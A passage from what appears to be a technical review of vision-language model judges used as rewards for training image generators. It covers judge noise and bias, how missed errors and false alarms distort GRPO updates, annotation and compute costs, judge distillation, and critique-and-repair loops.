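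Claude was the most consistent model but not the most accurate, since GPT-5.2 came closest to people's overall ranking of the seven processing methods. Different models disagreed about which image was better in 19% to 65% of pairs, far more often than any model disagreed with itself. For choices like these, bias is evidently a bigger problem than noise.

Repeated tests of error reports come mostly from neighbouring fields, and their results vary widely:

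- GPT-4o judged 236 charts five times in *Text2Vis* (2025), and 97.5% of the charts kept the same pass or fail result.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 54 illustrated research reports five times in *MMDeepResearch-Bench* (2026), and two runs gave the same pass or fail verdict only 73.3% of the time.

The reliability of numerical scores varies just as much. In *MMDeepResearch-Bench*, reliability between runs ranged from 0.15 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect, depending on what the judge was scoring. In *OpenVAM* (2026), where a judge scored written explanations of what draws people's attention in an image, repeated runs had rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.95. Reliability seems to depend more on the task than on whether the judge gives a score or a verdict.

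None of these studies had a judge list the errors in the same generated image several times. The try-on study by Ikezogwo and colleagues comes closest, with no errors listed for one image and 17 for a nearly identical one. Because the images weren't the same, the gap could reflect noise, a real difference or both. Overall scores for generated images are also noisy, since Luo and colleagues raised EditScore's accuracy by about seven points by averaging four runs.

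Models' judgements also vary with the wording of the instructions. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that, for every model tested, rewording the instructions changed judgements of images much more than judgements of text. A training run keeps its wording fixed, so this adds no noise within a group, but a judge that did well in one study may do worse with another study's instructions.

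Combining judges can help. In *EgoForge* (2026), three models scored 300 generated videos, and the reliability was 0.60 for a single judge and 0.82 for the average of all three. *VLIC* (2025), which trains an image compressor, averages a vision-language judge over several random seeds and discards any training pair on which the judge and LPIPS disagree. Using both worked better than using either alone. But averaging doesn't remove mistakes that several judges share, like those in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*.

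### What missed errors do to an update

Suppose image A has two equally serious errors, image B has one, and the judge notices each error independently with probability $p$. The reward falls with the number of errors the judge lists, so B should score higher. The judge ranks A above B only if it misses both errors in A and notices the one in B, which has probability $p(1-p)^2$.

| Chance of noticing each error | Correct order | Tie | Rank inversion |
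|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50.0% | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| 0.5, adding up three independent runs | 74.6% | 16.4% | 9.0% |
| 0.9 | 82.8% | 16.3% | 0.9% |

If A and B are the only images in the group, the higher-scoring one gets an advantage of +1 and the other −1, so an inversion reinforces the worse image as strongly as a correct ranking would reinforce the better one.

B's average advantage is the chance of a correct order minus the chance of an inversion, which is 0.375 when $p$ is 0.5 and 0.819 when $p$ is 0.9. Training with the weaker judge therefore still tends in the right direction, but individual updates are much less reliable. Establishing the right direction with the same confidence would take about 14 times as many pairs.

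The middle row assumes that the judge misses errors at random. If it misses the same errors in every run, combining three runs gives the same results as the top row.

### What false alarms do to an update

If false alarms lower every image's reward by the same amount, they cancel out in GRPO. GPT-5.4 finds artifacts almost everywhere, so this may do less harm in an overall reward than its 11.8% suggests, as long as it still finds more of them in worse images.

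Irregular false alarms do more damage. Suppose the judge reports 90% of real errors but also has a 50% chance of reporting one nonexistent error in each image. It then orders A and B correctly 68% of the time instead of 83%, and inversions rise from 0.9% to nearly 5%. Groups of good images are especially vulnerable. If eight images are all free of errors and the judge reports an error in one of them, that image gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38 each, so the largest update in the group is based on an error that doesn't exist.

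With local penalties, even a steady rate of false alarms doesn't cancel out, because the boxes fall in different places in different images. Each false alarm lowers the reward for something the generator drew correctly. Zhang and colleagues noticed that ImageDoctor's heatmaps tend to highlight faces and hands even when the anatomy is right. If such a judge also lowers the reward for the highlighted areas, a picture of a woman waving a normal hand gets a lower reward than it would if her hands were in her pockets. Averaging over more images doesn't correct this bias against hands.

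## What each kind of feedback costs

Using feedback takes labour or computation at three stages, and more detailed feedback usually takes more. First, people label images to train a judge. The judge then examines every image the generator makes during training. Finally, the generator needs images and updates to reach a given quality, though better feedback should reduce how many. A method can therefore reduce the work at one stage while increasing it at another.

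### Labelling images

For SDG-30K, Zhang and colleagues had 112 annotators spend about 1,085 hours on 30,096 images, or roughly 2.2 minutes per image. That covers drawing and describing the boxes, then rechecking the whole image for anything missed. A quarter of the images had no defects, so flawed images probably took longer than average.

Choosing the better of two images should be quicker than boxing the flaws in one, but developers of preference datasets usually publish the number of choices and not the time they took, so we can only work out a break-even point. Between 9 and 19 people judged most of the pairs behind HPSv3. One of those pairs would take as much labour as one boxed image if each choice took 7 to 14 seconds, depending on the number of people. A fair comparison would also have several people box each image, since two annotators often mark different flaws, and nine people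 would need nearly 20 minutes in total. Choices can also take almost no extra effort. PickScore's data came from people picking between images they had asked for anyway.

Overall scores can also take a lot of work to collect if people give them carefully. In *Z-Reward* (Jin, Cai and colleagues, 2026), annotators scored images from 1 to 5, in half-point steps, for match with the prompt, realism, aesthetics and physical plausibility. Their guide has 15 to 20 example images for every level of every quality. They then compared the images made for the same prompt, adjusted the scores by half a point where they saw a difference, and passed the results to a reviewer.

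Models can take over some of the work of writing error reports. In *RationalRewards*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) started from about 80,000 existing preference pairs. They gave a large vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-32B, the human preference for each pair and prompted it to explain the choice. They then tested whether the same model could recover the preference from the explanation alone, and discarded the 28% of explanations that failed. They trained a judge with 8 billion parameters on the rest. On the editing part of GenAI-Bench, it agreed with people on 80.1% of pairs, compared with 62.8% for a judge trained on the large model's explanations without the human preferences.

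The test checks the explanation without the images. If the large model wrongly reports a sixth finger in the losing picture, the explanation still identifies the right winner and passes. This method therefore saves labour on predicting preferences, but it doesn't ensure that the reported errors exist.

### Running the judge

Suppose the generator makes 12 images for a prompt. Giving each image one overall score takes 12 calls to the judge, while asking about eight criteria separately takes 96. In the try-on study, writing a rubric in a separate request raised the number of calls from 12 to 24.

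The number of calls is a rough measure, because a vision-language model reads its input in parallel but writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The table assumes 1,024 tokens per image and 750 per written explanation, both figures from Jin and colleagues, and one token per score or answer. It leaves out the instruction text.

| What the judge does | Calls | Image tokens read | Tokens written |
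|---|---|---|---|
| Scores each image | 12 | 12,288 | 12 |
| Explains, then scores each image | 12 | 12,288 | 9,012 |
| Answers eight questions per image in one request | 12 | 12,288 | 96 |
| Answers eight questions per image in separate requests | 96 | 98,304 | 96 |
| Compares every pair once | 66 | 135,168 | 66 |

The 96 short calls could well finish sooner than the 12 that include an explanation. A server can also store its processed version of an image and reuse it for all eight questions if the image comes before the question in the prompt.

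The separate questions follow *Lens*, whose instructions give the judge one criterion at a time. Its training run was much larger than this example. Each prompt had up to ten specific criteria plus a general one about whether the image is structurally coherent, and the generator made 24 images for each of 48 prompts at every one of 180 steps. With one call per criterion, that is up to 264 calls per prompt at each step and almost 2.3 million for the run, compared with about 207,000 for one score per image. Writing the criteria added little, since it happened only once for each of the 8,406 prompts.

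### Teaching a fast judge to copy a slow one

Written reasoning often makes a judge more accurate, but it accounts for nearly all the writing in the table. Jin and colleagues try to keep the accuracy without the writing. They first train a teacher with 27 billion parameters, which reasons about an image and then assigns a probability to each possible score. A student with 9 billion parameters learns to give the same probabilities straight away, by minimising

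$$\mathcal{L} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(q_T(s \mid x, c, d, \rho)\,\big\|\,q_S(s \mid x, c, d)\big)$$

where $q_T$ and $q_S$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities for score $s$, $x$ is the image, $c$ the prompt, $d$ the quality being scored and $\rho$ the teacher's reasoning. The student never sees $\rho$. The reward is the average score under its probabilities, $\sum_s s\,q_S(s)$.

Using probabilities also prevents ties. Suppose the judge gives the woman with six fingers a 30% chance of a 3, 60% of a 4 and 10% of a 5, and gives the version with a normal hand 10%, 60% and 30%. A judge that outputs only the most likely score gives both a 4. Averaging the scores by probability gives 3.8 and 4.2, so GRPO can rank them.

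The table shows how often several versions ranked two images for the same prompt as Jin and colleagues' annotators did.

| Judge | Agreement | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| 9B, trained on scores only | 74.6% | 1 |
| 9B, trained to reason for itself | 84.0% | about 750 |
| 9B, trained to reason with the teacher's guidance | 83.1% | about 750 |
| 9B student, copying the teacher's probabilities | 88.6% | 1 |
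| 27B teacher, with reasoning | 89.6% | – |

The student scores within a point of a teacher three times its size and beats judges of its own size that write out their reasoning. Jin and colleagues don't report the time per image. The speed-up must be far less than 750-fold, because the judge still has to read the image and appears to need a separate pass to score each of the four qualities.

It is less clear how much of this comes from reasoning, because the student also learned from a larger model and from full sets of probabilities instead of single scores. A useful control would be a second student that learned from a 27-billion-parameter teacher trained in the same way but without reasoning. The paper's closest comparison is a 27-billion-parameter judge trained only on scores, which reached 81.4%, but it also lacked the teacher's extra training on the size of score differences.

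Jin and colleagues then used the student to train an image generator. Instead of using GRPO, they calculated directly how the reward changes with the generator's weights, as in *Focus-N-Fix*. This works because the student's score is computed directly from its probabilities. After 10,000 iterations, annotators compared the new images with the original generator's on 400 prompts, without knowing which was which. The share of prompts on which they preferred the new image was 41.3 percentage points higher than the share on which they preferred the old one. That is a large improvement, but the only comparison is with the original generator, so training with another judge might have worked as well.

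The student can also no longer output explanations for its scores. It can give an image a lower score for a sixth finger, but a developer who wants to identify or repair the error has to use the teacher.

### Training to a given quality

Detailed feedback could still save money overall if the generator learned faster from it. Most image studies compare methods after the same number of updates, which ignores the cost of each update. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes a fuller comparison, using language models that solve mathematics problems.

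Ordinary GRPO rewards a whole solution if its final answer is correct. The more detailed method cuts each solution at five points and has the model finish it several times from each cut. The share of those attempts that end correctly estimates the chance of success from that point, and each segment gets credit for the change in that estimate.

With four endings per cut, the endings make up 91% of the generated tokens. A total of 12.25 million tokens allows 584 updates with ordinary GRPO and 50 with the detailed reward. The table shows the difference in accuracy from ordinary GRPO, in percentage points, for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, averaged over 12 pairs of training runs.

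| Comparison | Four endings | Two endings | One ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal updates | +1.5 | – | – |
| Equal tokens | −14.9 | −11.2 | −6.8 |
| Equal training time | −7.8 | −5.1 | −2.2 |

In an earlier set of five pairs, the deficit at equal tokens was 14.3 points. The deficit is smaller at equal time because the model generates the extra endings but never trains on them, so they take less time per token. With the same number of tokens, a run with four endings takes 0.14 hours and ordinary GRPO takes 0.43 hours.

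Singh and colleagues also gave four versions of the detailed reward as much time as ordinary GRPO needed to use up its token budget. All four scored lower than ordinary GRPO, the closest two by 1.1 points. Replacing the endings with a small model that predicts success brought accuracy at equal tokens to within a point of ordinary GRPO, but increased training time by nearly a quarter. Choosing problems that the model being trained was expected to solve about half the time did help, adding 0.8 points for this model at equal tokens. However, ordinary GRPO came within half a point of that result once they retuned its learning rate.

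#### Why images may differ

This study covers mathematical reasoning in text, so its findings may not apply to images. Its detailed reward takes a lot of compute because it needs many extra solutions. A heatmap or a list of boxes requires more computation by the judge but no extra images. CAST took barely more GPU time than Flow-GRPO, so localised credit can add very little compute when the same judge supplies the scores and the maps. BoxFlow-GRPO is likely to add more, because a second model has to generate reasoning and boxes for every image. DenseGRPO is the most similar to the method that did badly in the text study, because it has to finish many partial images.

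The method of comparison does carry over. A study of images should count the images made, the judge's calls and tokens, and the hours on every GPU, including those that run the judge. Wang and colleagues, for example, used 8 of their 16 GPUs only to run the judge while training their generators. Singh and colleagues also repeated their main comparisons many times and stated their predictions in advance, whereas several of the image studies trained each version once. A lead of one or two points in a single run is not enough to justify a judge that uses more compute.

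### Repairing the image instead

GRPO makes poor use of a written error report. Wang and colleagues use a judge that gives a written justification and a score from 1 to 4 for each of up to four qualities, such as faithfulness to the request and visual quality. During reinforcement learning, however, they average the scores into one number, and the generator never receives the justifications.

They also tried using the report to repair individual images. The judge writes a critique of the finished image and a more specific request. If any score is below 3, the generator makes one more attempt from the new request, with its weights unchanged. For the woman on the bridge, the new request might specify a red hat and five fingers on the raised hand.

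The table compares this loop with reinforcement learning on two image editors. ImgEdit and GEdit-Bench test general editing, and PICA-Bench tests physical effects such as shadows and reflections. EditReward is a judge that returns only a score.

| Editor and method | ImgEdit | GEdit-Bench | PICA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Kontext, unchanged | 3.52 | 6.51 | 41.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, EditReward | 3.66 | 6.88 | – |
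| Reinforcement learning, RationalRewards | 3.84 | 7.37 | 44.3 |
| Critique and second attempt | 4.01 | 7.23 | 48.1 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit, unchanged | 4.27 | 7.56 | 49.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, EditReward | 4.25 | 7.77 | – |
| Reinforcement learning, RationalRewards | 4.38 | 8.29 | 54.1 |
| Critique and second attempt | 4.43 | 8.33 | 55.7 |

The loop does better than reinforcement learning with the same judge in five of the six comparisons, though on Qwen-Image-Edit the first two leads are tiny. It is unclear what these rows measure, because the tables list the loop as an alternative to reinforcement learning, but one passage in the text describes it as an addition to the trained model. The detailed scores suggest that it is an alternative. On GEdit-Bench, reinforcement learning raised FLUX.1 Kontext's visual quality from 7.37 to 8.24, while the loop reached only 7.61. If the loop had started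 from the trained model, it would have undone most of that improvement.

The same scores suggest that the two methods suit different faults. The loop matched or beat reinforcement learning at following the instruction on both editors, but did worse on visual quality. This is probably because a clearer request can specify the colour of a hat without improving the generator's ability to draw hands.

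Some of the benefit comes from the longer request alone. Wang and colleagues tested a tool that rewrites the request before seeing any image. On PICA-Bench, it achieved 60% of the loop's gain with FLUX.1 Kontext but only 21% with Qwen-Image-Edit. Seeing the failed image therefore helps both editors, but it helps Qwen-Image-Edit, the stronger one, much more.

#### The cost per image

Reinforcement learning uses extra compute once, during training, while a repair loop uses it for every image generated. Wang and colleagues report that the critique takes about 0.4 seconds per image, not counting the second attempt. They give two very different figures for training one generator, about 384 GPU hours in the text and about 16 in the table of settings.

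If the critique occupies one GPU for those 0.4 seconds, 16 GPU hours would be enough for 144,000 critiques, and 384 for about 3.5 million. Redrawing takes longer, since *Lens* needs 3.15 seconds to make a large image on an H100 GPU. If every image needed both a critique and a second attempt at that speed, the same hours would cover only about 16,000 or 390,000 images. For a few thousand pictures, the loop clearly uses less compute than training, but for a popular service it uses more.

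When the report is used in the loop, a false alarm wastes one attempt and may replace a good picture with a worse one, since the loop as described doesn't compare the two. If the report is used in a reward, the false alarm changes the generator's weights and can affect later pictures too.

In their repair test with GPT-Image-1.5, Zhang and colleagues also compared their boxes with ImageDoctor's heatmaps. Annotators preferred the repair made with boxes for 11.0% of the images and the one made with heatmaps for 3.9%, so the format of the report rarely mattered.

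#### Turning repairs into training data

A repaired image can also be used for training, which avoids the extra work of repairing images when the model is used. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) call their version of this RPO in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Generative Models via Rich Preference Optimization*. One vision-language model, LLaVA-Critic, writes a critique of how an image departs from its prompt, and another, Qwen2.5-VL, turns the critique into an editing instruction. An editing method based on ControlNet then carries out the instruction while keeping the result close to the original image.

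A reward model compares the original with the edited image, and the better one becomes the preferred image in a training pair. About 60% of the edits scored higher than the original on ImageReward, and in the remaining pairs the original is preferred. Zhao and colleagues made 100,000 pairs this way and trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL on them with a form of DPO. They report large gains even for models already trained with DPO on human choices, though they measured these gains with reward models.

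Each pair requires a critique, an instruction, an edit and two scores, but no human labels or new images from the generator being trained. The pairs may also provide some of the benefit of localised feedback without a map. If two pictures of the woman differ only in her hand, only the hand can explain why one is preferred. In practice, the edits also change other parts of the picture, so those changes may affect the preference too.

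Critiques don't always help. GPT-4o wrote worse editing instructions when it first wrote its own critique of the image than when it went straight to the instruction, but much better ones when it used LLaVA-Critic's critique. The final labels also depend on the reward model's accuracy. Hong and colleagues found that ImageReward often scores a flawed image above a clean one, so it could easily label a correctly repaired hand as the worse picture, and DPO would then train the generator towards the image with the extra finger.
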